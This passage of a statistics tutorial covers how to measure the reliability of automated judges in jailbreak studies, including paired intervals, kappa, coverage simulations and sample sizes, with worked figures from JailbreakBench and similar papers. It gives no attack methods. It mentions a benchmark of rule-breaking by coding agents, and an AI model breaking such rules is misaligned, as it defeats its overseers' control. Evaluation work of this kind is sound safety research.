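With 16 discordant pairs, the three paired methods lead to the same conclusion. They differ more when discordant pairs are scarce, and in the tests reported by the papers that introduced them, both newer methods covered the true difference more reliably than the simple interval. If two judges were right on the same 90 cases and wrong on the same 10, the simple interval would be 0 to 0, while Newcombe's would be −3.5 to 3.5 points and Tango's −3.7 to 3.7. Two judges that never disagree in 100 cases could therefore still differ in accuracy by more than 3 points overall.

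Tango also reworked an example from a medical statistics textbook and found that its author had added the (b − c)²/n term instead of subtracting it, which made the interval too wide. Software now reduces the risk of such errors. Newcombe complained in 1998 that the most widely used packages had no adequate procedure for paired differences, but a package on CRAN, the public archive of software for the statistical language R, now computes score-based intervals for them.

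### The comparison in JailbreakBench

In 2024, *JailbreakBench* compared six judges on the same 300 cases. Its results show how much a reader can work out without the paired table. The error counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Judge | Agreement | False positives, of 190 | False negatives, of 110 | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 19 | 10 | 29 |
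| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 25 | 12 | 37 |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 51 | 14 | 65 |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 17 | 67 | 84 |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 56.0% | 122 | 10 | 132 |

Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, judged one more of the 300 cases correctly than GPT-4 did. When the discordant counts (the cases that only one judge got right) differ by one, the exact p-value is always 1. The two judges could have shared at most 19 false positives and 6 false negatives, which would leave 7 discordant cases and a margin of 1.7 points around the 0.3-point difference. If they shared no errors, there would be 57 discordant cases and a margin of 4.9 points. The summary table therefore can't show whether the judges are within about 2 points of each other or whether either could be ahead by 5.

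Llama-3-70B's 12.3-point lead over the HarmBench classifier is statistically significant no matter how many errors the two judges share. If the classifier also made all 28 of Llama-3-70B's errors, the simple interval would be 8.6 to 16.1 points. If they shared none, it would be 6.2 to 18.5 points, and the exact p-value would still be below 0.001.

Llama Guard 2 made nine more errors than Llama-3-70B, but whether that difference is statistically significant depends on how many errors the two share. The exact p-value would be 0.004 if Llama Guard 2 repeated all of Llama-3-70B's errors and about 0.32 if it repeated none. *JailbreakBench* describes Llama Guard 2 as only slightly worse than the two leaders, but readers can't tell from the published percentages whether it is worse at all. The human labels and the automated judges' results for these cases are public, so anyone can count the discordant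 pairs.

Two judges with equal totals can also make different kinds of error. Llama-3-70B missed fewer harmful responses than GPT-4 (6 against 10) but raised more false alarms (22 against 19), and these differences nearly cancel in the agreement rate. A team that cares most about missed harm should run the paired test on the harmful cases alone. Here that would leave 110 cases and a difference of four, which is too small to be statistically significant in the exact test.

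The NeurIPS version of *JailbreakBench* says that Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 performed similarly as judges. The team chose Llama-3-70B because anyone can download it, whereas GPT-4 was expensive to query and its owner could change it, so the choice did not depend on a single case. When two judges are this close, cost and reproducibility are good grounds for choosing between them.

### Judges used since

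The HarmBench classifier remained in use after its poor result in *JailbreakBench*. *JailbreakBench* traced the classifier's high false positive rate to the 100 harmless examples added to the comparison. A paired test can show that the gap between two judges is too large to be sampling error for that mix of cases, but a different mix could change the size of the gap or even which judge does better.

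*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) compared judges on 2,000 hand-labelled responses. The HarmBench classifier had the highest accuracy of the open judges it tried, so the paper used that classifier throughout. Llama-3-70B agreed with humans more often under the paper's own grading instructions than under those from *JailbreakBench*. A judge's ranking therefore depends partly on the instructions researchers give it.

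Their sample is much larger, but the 2,000 responses answer only 50 requests, about 40 each, and comparing both judges on every response does not make the responses independent. If the per-case differences between two judges had a correlation of only 0.1 within a request, the 2,000 cases would carry about as much information as 400 independent ones.

*Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (2024) compared six judges on 100 cases and also chose the HarmBench classifier. GPT-4 missed the fewest harmful responses, but the researchers preferred an open model with a published configuration.

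Other teams were still choosing GPT-4 in 2026. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared it with Gemini-2.5-Flash on 100 responses, 49 of them harmful. GPT-4 judged 96 correctly and Gemini slightly fewer, and the team made GPT-4 its default judge. Since GPT-4 made only four errors, Gemini would have needed at least ten, including the same four, for the exact test to show a significant difference. GPT-4's slight lead is therefore a weak reason to prefer the older model.

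*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses GPT-4-0613, the same version that *JailbreakBench* tested two years before. On 100 cases, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 92, while a keyword judge agreed on 62. The published error rates fit 38 harmful and 62 harmless cases. Even if the two judges never made a mistake on the same case, the lower end of the simple interval for the 30-point difference would be 18 points, so 100 cases were plenty to rule out the keyword judge. Both judges missed 5 of the 38 harmful cases (a false negative rate of 13.2%), and GPT-4's whole advantage came from raising fewer false alarms, 3 compared with 33.

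## Intervals for Cohen's kappa and why the base rate matters

Many papers report Cohen's kappa alongside the agreement rate or in place of it. If a judge and a human annotator both call most cases harmless, they will often agree even if neither reads the responses. Kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their own overall share of each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

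In the invented 100-case table, the judge called 42 cases harmful and the humans called 40 harmful. By chance, both would say "harmful" in 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.168 of cases and "harmless" in 0.58 × 0.60 = 0.348. Chance agreement is therefore 0.516, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) = 0.384 / 0.484 = 0.79

### The standard error

The simplest approximation divides the standard error of the agreement rate by 1 − p_e:

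SE(κ) ≈ √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e)

For the invented team this is 0.03/0.484 = 0.062, which gives a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.91.

Jacob Cohen published this formula when he introduced kappa in 1960, and textbooks still print it. Nine years later he helped to correct it. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, explain that the original derivation rested on contradictory assumptions. It held each rater's totals fixed while letting the cells of the table vary freely. Their replacement fixes only the number of cases:

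Var(κ) = (A + B − C) / (n(1 − p_e)⁴)

- A = Σ p_ii[(1 − p_e) − (r_i + c_i)(1 − p_o)]², summed over the two cells where the raters agree
- B = (1 − p_o)² × Σ p_ij(c_i + r_j)², summed over the two cells where they disagree
- C = (p_o p_e − 2p_e + p_o)²

Here, p_ij is the share of cases where the judge gave label i and the humans gave label j, r_i is the share of all cases that the judge gave label i, and c_i is the share that the humans gave label i. For the invented table, A is 0.1305, B is 0.0010 and C is 0.1105. The variance is 0.0210/5.488 = 0.0038, and the standard error is again 0.062.

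The two formulas don't always match this closely. Fleiss and colleagues found that the older formula overestimated the variance in many numerical examples. In their illustration, with 200 cases and three categories, it gives a standard error of 0.062 instead of the correct 0.054.

### Verbal grades

Papers often describe kappa in words, usually with a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On that scale, 0 to 0.20 is slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and 0.81 to 1 is almost perfect. The invented judge's kappa of 0.79 is "substantial", but its interval of 0.67 to 0.91 extends well into "almost perfect", so 100 cases are too few to tell which label applies.

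The cut-off points are also arbitrary. Landis and Koch offered no evidence for them, and Fleiss later proposed a different scale on which anything above 0.75 is excellent and anything below 0.40 is poor.

*JailbreakBench* shows how small a difference can change a judge's grade. From the error counts worked out earlier, GPT-4's kappa against the human labels was 0.795 and Llama-3-70B's was 0.805. Llama-3-70B got only one more label right out of 300, but when the kappas are rounded to two decimals, its agreement is "almost perfect" and GPT-4's is "substantial".

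### The same agreement rate with fewer harmful cases

Suppose another team labels 100 cases and also finds 90% agreement, but humans call only 5 of its cases harmful.

| | Human label: harmful | Human label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Judge: harmless | 3 | 88 | 91 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Chance agreement is now 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.95 = 0.869, and κ is 0.031/0.131 = 0.24. The simple formula gives an interval of −0.21 to 0.69, and the corrected one gives −0.08 to 0.56. On Landis and Koch's scale, the corrected interval runs from worse than chance to moderate agreement, and the simple one extends to substantial agreement.

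The interval is wide because 1 − p_e has shrunk from 0.484 to 0.131, so the same uncertainty about the agreement rate is divided by a much smaller number. With so few harmful cases, a single label can also change κ substantially. If the judge had caught one more harmful response, κ would have been 0.36, and with one fewer it would have been 0.10. In the first table, catching one more only raises κ from 0.79 to 0.81. Neither formula is reliable with five harmful cases, since both assume that κ is normally distributed across samples. Some teams instead compute a bootstrap interval by resampling their cases.

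In *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), three language models judged whether a weak target model had failed on adversarial prompts, which it nearly always had. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of the responses, but their kappas ranged from −0.05 to −0.11. The published percentages fit 30 prompts, the size of the pilot, although the full study had 45. With 30 prompts, one judge passed a single response and another passed three different ones, so they agreed on 26 and κ was −0.05. If the first judge's one pass had been among the other's three, κ would have been 0.47.

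A low base rate reduces kappa even if the judge doesn't change. In the next table, both of the invented judge's error rates stay at 10% and only the share of harmful cases varies.

| Base rate | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 0.516 | 0.79 | 86% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.756 | 0.59 | 50% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.824 | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.884 | 0.14 | 8% |

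About two thirds of the difference between the two teams' kappas (0.79 and 0.24) comes from the base rate. The rest comes from one judge missing three of its five harmful cases, which could easily be chance.

Kappas from samples with different base rates therefore can't be compared directly. But the fall in kappa also reflects a real drop in precision, so this judge's flags deserve less trust.

### Whether to drop kappa

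In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described high agreement with low kappa as a paradox, and several recent papers cite this problem as a reason to omit kappa. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared a GPT-5.1 judge with the majority vote of three experts on 100 responses. They report 90% agreement on whether a response was unsafe, with an interval of 83% to 95%, and omit kappa because one label dominated. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), which studies how language models judge pairs of answers, reports raw agreement along with PABAK and Gwet's AC1, two alternatives to kappa that are less affected by a dominant label.

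*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out a worse problem with raw agreement, which is that when one label dominates, a judge can score well by always giving that label. On the second team's 100 cases, a judge that called everything harmless would agree with humans 95% of the time, 5 percentage points more than the real judge, but its kappa would be 0.

The alternatives, PABAK and AC1, also fail this test. For two labels, PABAK is 2p_o − 1, so it always ranks judges in the same order as raw agreement. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two raters' shares of "harmful" labels.

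| Judge, on the second team's cases | Agreement | PABAK | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's judge | 90% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Always "harmless" | 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 |

Only kappa ranks the useless judge lower. This supports the choice of kappa in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tested judges of chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The paper chose kappa on the grounds that it handles unbalanced labels well. Kappa gives a judge no credit for repeating the common label, but the same judge's kappa still changes with the base rate.

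Papers also sometimes use the paradox to explain away a low kappa. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, compared judges with human annotators on several kinds of violation. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind and about −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare ones. The paper attributes the negative scores largely to how rare the violations were. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, gives the same explanation for a kappa of −0.11 alongside 78.6% agreement.

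A rare label makes kappa unstable but doesn't force it to zero. If the second team's judge had caught four of the five harmful cases and raised one false alarm, κ would have been 0.79 at the same 5% base rate. With two labels, κ is negative only when the product of the two agreement counts is smaller than the product of the two disagreement counts. In a sample of 100 with at least 90% agreement, that can happen only if the raters never agreed on the rarer label. So unless the *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* sample was much larger, its judge and annotators probably flagged few or none of the same violations of those two kinds. This could be chance if there were only a handful of cases, but it doesn't show that the judge works.

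Khandelwal is more careful, treating a kappa near zero as a sign of skewed labels and reporting how often the judges disagreed on each type of task. They never disagreed on reasoning prompts but did on a third of instruction-following prompts, a difference that neither kappa nor the overall agreement rate would reveal.

### Reporting the two error rates

When a judge is checked against human labels, the false negative and false positive rates are usually more useful to report. The judge that labels everything "harmless" would have a false negative rate of 100%. The second team's judge missed 3 of 5 harmful cases (60%, with a Wilson interval of 23% to 88%) and flagged 7 of 95 harmless ones (7%, interval 4% to 14%), so the team knows a fair amount about its false alarms but almost nothing about how often it misses harm.

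These rates don't change with the base rate, provided the harmful and harmless cases don't become easier or harder to judge. But a judge will have a lower false positive rate on a sample full of blunt refusals than on one full of evasive answers, even if both contain the same share of harmful responses.

*Balanced Accuracy* recommends choosing judges by the average of the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases cleared. This average is 90% for the first team's judge, 66% for the second's and 50% for any judge that always gives the same label. It doesn't depend on the base rate, but it is still imprecise when there are few harmful cases. A Wald-type interval for the 66% runs from about 45% to 88%, so the second judge might be no better than one that ignores the response. The average also gives missed harm and false alarms equal weight, which few teams would choose deliberately.

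The same paper argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true label is known. That seems right if the human label is treated as the truth. Kappa makes more sense for comparing two annotators, or two judges, when neither is the standard. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compares judges with one another, reports both chance-corrected measures and raw agreement. A reader with the four counts can calculate all of these measures.

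### Kappa across twelve models

Differences in kappa also matter when one judge scores several target models. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) tested each of twelve models with 400 plain harmful requests and the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. One person re-checked about 10% of the judge's labels, or roughly 80 replies per model. Kappa was lowest for the models that were easiest to jailbreak, and its correlation with the ASR under the templates was −0.96.

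Pal concludes that the judge makes more mistakes on the models with the highest ASRs, so measurement error differs between the models being compared. Kappa can't show whether those mistakes raise or lower the ASR. As a stress test, Pal subtracted every incoherent reply from the successes. Small models still had much higher ASRs than large ones, but the apparent lead of one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, over others of its size depended on how such replies were counted.

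The paper reports kappas rather than counts. The last two columns below are estimates that assume the re-checked replies were a random tenth of both sets.

| Model | ASR with templates | Kappa | Flagged replies among 80 | Disagreements among 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70.8% | 0.71 | 33 | 11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.80 | 26 | 7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 41.0% | 0.84 | 19 | 5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.4% | 0.85 | 12 | 3 |
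| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.6% | 0.91 | 6 | 1 |

A single disagreement would account for Qwen2.5-72B's kappa of 0.91, and a second would have lowered it to about 0.8. The highest and lowest kappas in the table have standard errors of about 0.08 to 0.10, so the gap of 0.20 between them has a margin of error of about 0.24. Kappa alone can't distinguish even these two models. Pal warns that differences of a few hundredths mean little, which if anything understates the problem.

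The disagreement counts are better evidence. Eleven in 80 against one in 80 is a difference of about 12 percentage points, with a simple interval of roughly 5 to 20. The base rate can't explain the trend either, because a judge with constant error rates would have a lower kappa on rarely jailbroken models, and here kappa was higher on them. So the judge probably did disagree with the reviewer more often on the weakest model, possibly because its replies were harder to judge. Under the templates, 31% of them were neither clear refusals nor clear compliance, while Qwen2.5-72B mostly refused.

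The correlation of −0.96 is harder to accept. If each kappa has a standard error of at least 0.08, the twelve values should scatter around any trend by about that much, but they scatter by only about 0.02. All the models answered the same requests, so their sampling errors may be partly correlated, but probably not enough to explain so little scatter. Re-checked samples larger than the paper describes would explain it. The counts for each model would help settle the question.

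Pal recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model. That is good advice, but for the safest models, 80 replies are too few to estimate the false negative rate precisely. If about 6 of Qwen2.5-72B's 80 replies were harmful and the judge caught them all, the Wilson interval for its false negative rate would still run from 0% to 39%.

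## Simulation tests of interval methods in small samples

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advised people who test language models to use textbook standard errors. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, so the average score estimates how the model would do on all of them. By the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the individual scores. For scores of 0 and 1, the resulting 95% interval is the Wald interval. When questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which is usually larger.

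The theorem applies to large samples. Miller mentions this condition but gives no minimum, and one of the tests in the paper's main example has only 164 questions. Many checks of jailbreak judges use about 100 cases, and their false negative rates are calculated from even fewer. Bowyer and colleagues tested the usual interval methods on samples of this size. Arawjo (2026) did the same in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses an interval method automatically.

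### How a simulation measures coverage

A simulation can measure how often an interval method captures the true agreement rate because the researcher sets that rate, which is unknown in real data. If the rate is set to 90%, a program draws 30 artificial cases, each with a 90% chance of agreement, computes the interval and records whether it contains 90%. The program repeats this many times, and the share of intervals that contain 90% is the estimated coverage.

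Simulation is unnecessary for a single rate and a simple interval formula. The coverage is the sum of the binomial probabilities of all the counts whose interval contains the true rate.

| True agreement rate | Cases | Wald coverage | Wilson coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 80.9% | 97.4% |
| 95% | 30 | 78.2% | 93.9% |
| 90% | 100 | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 95% | 100 | 87.7% | 96.6% |

In the first row, the Wald interval misses the true rate mostly when the judge scores high. A judge with a true rate of 90% gets 29 or 30 of 30 cases right in 18% of samples. The Wald interval for 29 runs from 90.2% to 103.1%, and the interval for 30 has zero width at 100%, so both exclude the true rate.

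With 100 cases, the two methods are almost equally good if the true rate is 90%, but the Wald interval is much worse if it is 95%. A team doesn't know the true rate, so it can't tell which situation it is in.

Simulation is necessary when the method or the data are too complicated for this kind of sum. Its results have sampling error too. If the true coverage is 95%, the standard error of the estimated coverage is 0.5 percentage points with 2,000 simulated datasets and 1.3 with 300.

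### Intervals for one rate

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases). With 100 cases, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so they missed it about once in 13 samples instead of once in 20. Wald coverage was worse in smaller samples. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals from a uniform prior stayed close to 95% coverage at every size.

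This test favours the Bayesian interval, because its average coverage has to be 95% when the true rates come from a uniform distribution and the analysis assumes a uniform prior. The researchers therefore repeated the test with true rates concentrated around 17%, 50% and 83%, and with rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. With the concentrated rates, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in the smallest samples, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem shrank quickly as the samples grew.

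Arawjo provides a more independent check, using twelve fixed rates from 2% to 98%. Seven of them are at most 10% or at least 90%, where a good judge's error and agreement rates should lie. The table gives the average coverage over the twelve rates, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and sample size.

| Method | 15 cases | 30 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases | Lowest in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
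| Wald | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% | 17% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% | 17% |
| Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 97% | 94% | 95% | 95% | 81% |

A sample size of ten and a true error rate of 2% would explain the low figures in the last column. At that size and rate, 82% of samples contain no errors, so the Wald interval usually has zero width. The Bayesian interval contains the true rate when a sample has no errors, but a single error raises its lower limit to 2.3%, just above the true rate.

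The Clopper–Pearson interval averaged 97.6% and never fell below 95.0%, as its guarantee requires. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate.

Arawjo also drew small samples from large sets of real benchmark results and treated the average of the full set as the true value. The Wald interval did better here, with 85% coverage at 15 cases and 95% at 100, presumably because fewer of the rates were extreme. The Wilson interval's coverage was about 96% at every sample size.

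### The bootstrap

To compute a bootstrap interval, a program draws a new sample of the same size from the team's cases, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the statistic for that sample, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The method needs no formula for the standard error, which makes it convenient for statistics such as kappa. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages.

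The bootstrap also had low coverage in Bowyer and colleagues' simulation, almost identical to the Wald interval's in the table above. The two are similar because both use the observed rate in place of the true one. Resampling a set of 0s and 1s amounts to drawing new samples from a population whose true rate equals the observed rate. After a perfect score, every resample is perfect too, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, like the Wald interval. The same weakness probably affects bootstrap intervals for kappa when a sample has only a handful of harmful cases.

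Arawjo tested five variants of the bootstrap and strongly advises against using it for intervals with fewer than 100 cases. When two systems answered the same artificial questions, none of the five reached 95% coverage even at 100 cases. Their average coverage ranged from 86% to 92%.

But the artificial data include very lopsided comparisons, in which one system almost never succeeds where the other fails. On samples of 100 from real benchmarks, the same five variants covered the true difference 94.5% to 96.9% of the time, but with 15 cases they covered it only about 78% to 90% of the time. The warning therefore seems right for a few dozen cases but too strong for 100 ordinary ones. For agreement and error rates, there is little reason to use the bootstrap at any sample size, since better intervals are just as easy to compute.

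### Intervals for two judges

If a paper reports only two agreement rates, or tested the two judges on different cases, readers have to treat the samples as independent. Bowyer and colleagues found that, for small independent samples, the textbook 95% interval for the difference between two rates contained the true difference far less than 95% of the time.

The simulation also covered intervals for the odds ratio. In the invented example, the odds of being right are 90 to 10 for judge A and 84 to 16 for judge B, so the odds ratio is 9/5.25, or about 1.7. The standard interval for this ratio, based on Fisher's exact test, has guaranteed coverage but can be infinitely wide, which makes it useless. In the simulation, this happened to 17% of the intervals with 10 cases and 1.9% with 100.

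Their Bayesian alternative draws many plausible rates for each judge from its posterior distribution and compares them in pairs. This also gives the probability that one judge is better than the other, which is about 89% for judge A with uniform priors. The calculation does not account for both judges having scored the same cases.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired results, as when two judges grade the same cases. The pairs were usually positively correlated. In small samples, the paired Wald interval and the bootstrap again fell well short of their nominal coverage. A Bayesian model that estimates the two rates and their correlation together did well, though the simulated data came from that same model.

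Arawjo tested this Bayesian method and the intervals of Newcombe, Tango, and Bonett and Price (2012) on data from other models. The Bonett–Price interval adds one case to each of the two discordant counts and then applies the simple paired formula. For judges A and B, it runs from −2.2 to 14.0 percentage points, compared with −1.8 to 13.8 without the extra cases.

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest in any setting | Average width in points |
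|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26 |
| Newcombe | 97.8% | 91.0% | 27 |
| Bayesian, paired | 97.4% | 89.0% | 27 |
| Tango | 97.1% | 90.3% | 28 |
| Bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 19 |

Arawjo recommends Bonett–Price. A method by May and Johnson gave narrower intervals with 96% average coverage, but Arawjo rejected it because its coverage fell to 80% in one setting.

Arawjo considers Bonett–Price better than the paired Bayesian method because its lowest coverage was higher and it gave fewer false positives. But each setting had only 300 datasets, so the gap between their lowest coverages, 91.7% and 89.0%, is only eight datasets and could easily be due to chance. When there was no real difference, Bonett–Price wrongly found one 1.2% of the time and the Bayesian method 2.3%, both far below the permitted 5%. Bonett–Price is more conservative, so it also detected fewer real differences,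 20% compared with 24%. The first four methods in the table perform similarly enough that a team already using Newcombe's or Tango's interval has no strong reason to switch.

Another limitation of the Bayesian method is that it deteriorates beyond about 125 cases, according to Arawjo. Bowyer and colleagues could not have seen this because their samples stopped at 100. The cause is probably computational. Their program draws 10,000 combinations of two rates and a correlation from the prior and weights each by how well it fits the data. As the sample grows, fewer combinations fit well, so the interval depends on a small number of them. More draws would probably help, but the other methods don't have this problem.

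Teams often compare more than two judges. Six judges, as in *JailbreakBench*, make 15 pairs, and if each pair gets a 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses the true agreement rate is well above 5%. For small samples, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which raises the confidence level of each interval so that all of them together should contain the true rates 95% of the time. With 15 pairs, each interval needs a confidence level of 0.95^(1/15), or 99.7%, which makes it about 50% wider.

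### F1 scores

Some papers summarise a judge with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of its precision and the share of harmful cases it catches. In terms of counts, it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. The judge in the invented 100-case table has 36, 6 and 4, so its F1 score is 72/82, or 87.8%. The 54 true negatives don't enter the formula, so the score rests on only 46 of the 100 cases.

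F1 is not an average of independent scores, so the CLT doesn't apply to it directly. A standard workaround, the delta method, approximates the formula by a straight line near the observed counts. Bowyer and colleagues derive the resulting standard error:

SE = √(F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN))

For the invented judge, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, and the interval runs from 80% to 95%. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian alternative starts from a uniform prior over the four cells of the table, which amounts to adding one case to each cell and gives an interval of about 77% to 93%. In their simulation, the Bayesian intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage, while the bootstrap intervals were consistently too narrow.

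### Whether the textbook method is good enough

Bowyer and colleagues agree that CLT methods usually suffice when their assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use, no worse in large samples and much better in small ones. The slowest Bayesian calculation they timed took a fifth of a second. They don't name a sample size at which the CLT becomes safe, because they think it depends too much on context to be known in advance.

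The Wald interval's exact coverages, given earlier, support them. A team can also split a large sample into several small ones. If it labels 300 cases and reports agreement separately for ten kinds of harm, each figure rests on about 30 cases.

Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 cases, below which evalstats prints no statistics. This minimum is loosely based on the simulations, where controlling false positives without losing the power to detect real differences was hardest at 15 cases. It also reflects earlier evidence that methods for correcting judge error work poorly with very few human labels.

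The limit is best read as a precaution, because the Wilson interval still had 96% coverage at 15 cases. If a sample contains only ten harmful responses, a team should still report the interval for its judge's false negative rate, even though it will be very wide. Leaving it out would hide how uncertain that rate is.

### Several responses to the same request

All of these results assume independent cases, except for one further test by Bowyer and colleagues. Several responses to the same request are not independent, and Miller warns against treating them as separate cases when computing an ordinary standard error.

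Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of cases in the same group:

SE² = SE²(CLT) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different cases in the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If cases in the same group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

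A simpler formula follows when every group has the same size. Suppose there are k requests with m responses each, so n = km. Let σ² be the variance of a single score and ρ the correlation between two scores from the same request. Each request contributes m(m − 1) products, which average ρσ², so the extra term is

k × m(m − 1) × ρσ² / n² = (m − 1)ρσ²/n

Adding this to the ordinary variance, σ²/n, gives

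(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. For 300 labelled cases it works out as follows:

| Requests × responses | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 3 | 250 | 188 | 150 |
| 30 × 10 | 158 | 81 | 55 |
| 10 × 30 | 77 | 31 | 19 |

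If an evaluation has 30 requests with ten responses each, and the correlation between responses to the same request is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 and the effective sample size is 300/3.7, or about 81. If the judge agreed with humans on 270 of the 300 cases, the ordinary Wilson interval would be 86% to 93%. Using the effective sample size of 81 would widen it to 82% to 95%.

As the number of responses per request (m) grows, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ, so 20 requests with a correlation of 0.3 can never be equivalent to more than 67 independent cases. Ten more labels are therefore more useful on ten new requests than on one existing request.

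The correlation varies considerably between tests. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The last two columns below are calculated from the published ratios, assuming groups of equal size.

| Benchmark | Clustered / ordinary standard error | Design effect | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
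| RACE-H (reading) | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

MGSM is the most similar to a jailbreak sample because each of its 250 questions appears in ten languages, much as a jailbreak study sends each request through several attacks. But these correlations describe whether a model answers correctly, and a judge's errors could be more or less correlated. A team can estimate the correlation from its own labels. To compare two judges, it needs the correlation between the case-by-case differences in their scores, and Miller also gives a clustered formula for those differences.

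The clustered standard error can also fail in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that clustered intervals, like ordinary ones, had coverage below 95%. This is expected because the method estimates variation between groups from the groups in the sample, and ten requests provide only ten observations of it. The clustered interval also has zero width when the score is perfect.

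Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had correct coverage at every size. The data were again simulated from that same model, and the correlation within groups averaged about 0.6, higher than on any of Miller's three benchmarks. The model still did well when the researchers tried other true rates, but they kept the same distribution of correlations in their checks with fixed rates. Clustered standard errors might therefore do better on real data than in this test.

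Evalstats has versions of the Wilson and Bonett–Price intervals for repeated runs of the same questions, but Arawjo leaves validating them to later work. Until someone tests such methods on judge data, a cautious team could label only one response per request, which removes the dependence between responses to the same request, or calculate its interval using the number of requests as the sample size.

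## Sample sizes and agreement rates in published jailbreak studies

A jailbreak study depends on a sample of requests sent to the models and a sample of responses that people label to check the judge. Both samples are usually small in published studies.

### How many requests studies use

Beyer and colleagues reviewed the field in March 2025 and found that the most common test sets contain about 100 to 500 harmful requests. Many studies use only part of a set, and the review's examples used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. If an attack succeeds on half of its requests, the Wilson interval for its ASR extends about 15 points either side of 50% with 40 requests, 13 with 50, 10 with 100, 8 with 159 and 4 with 500.

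These margins cover only chance in the choice of requests. Beyer and colleagues expect the actual uncertainty to be much larger, because a model's replies vary from one run to the next and real requests may not resemble those in the benchmarks.

Researchers often use fewer requests to save computing. At its default settings, one standard attack needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the network) for every request. Researchers also leave out requests they consider too easy or badly written. They often don't document which requests they kept, so anyone who wants a fair comparison has to rerun the earlier methods on the new subset. Beyer and colleagues argue that using subsets therefore increases the total amount of computing the field uses.

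They also make the case that a set of only 50 requests can be enough to demonstrate a large effect. An attack that succeeds on all 50 has a Wilson interval of 93% to 100%, so it clearly works on that kind of request. But if a rival succeeds on 47 of the same 50, the totals differ by three, which is fewer than the six required for a significant difference under the exact test.

### One comparison re-examined

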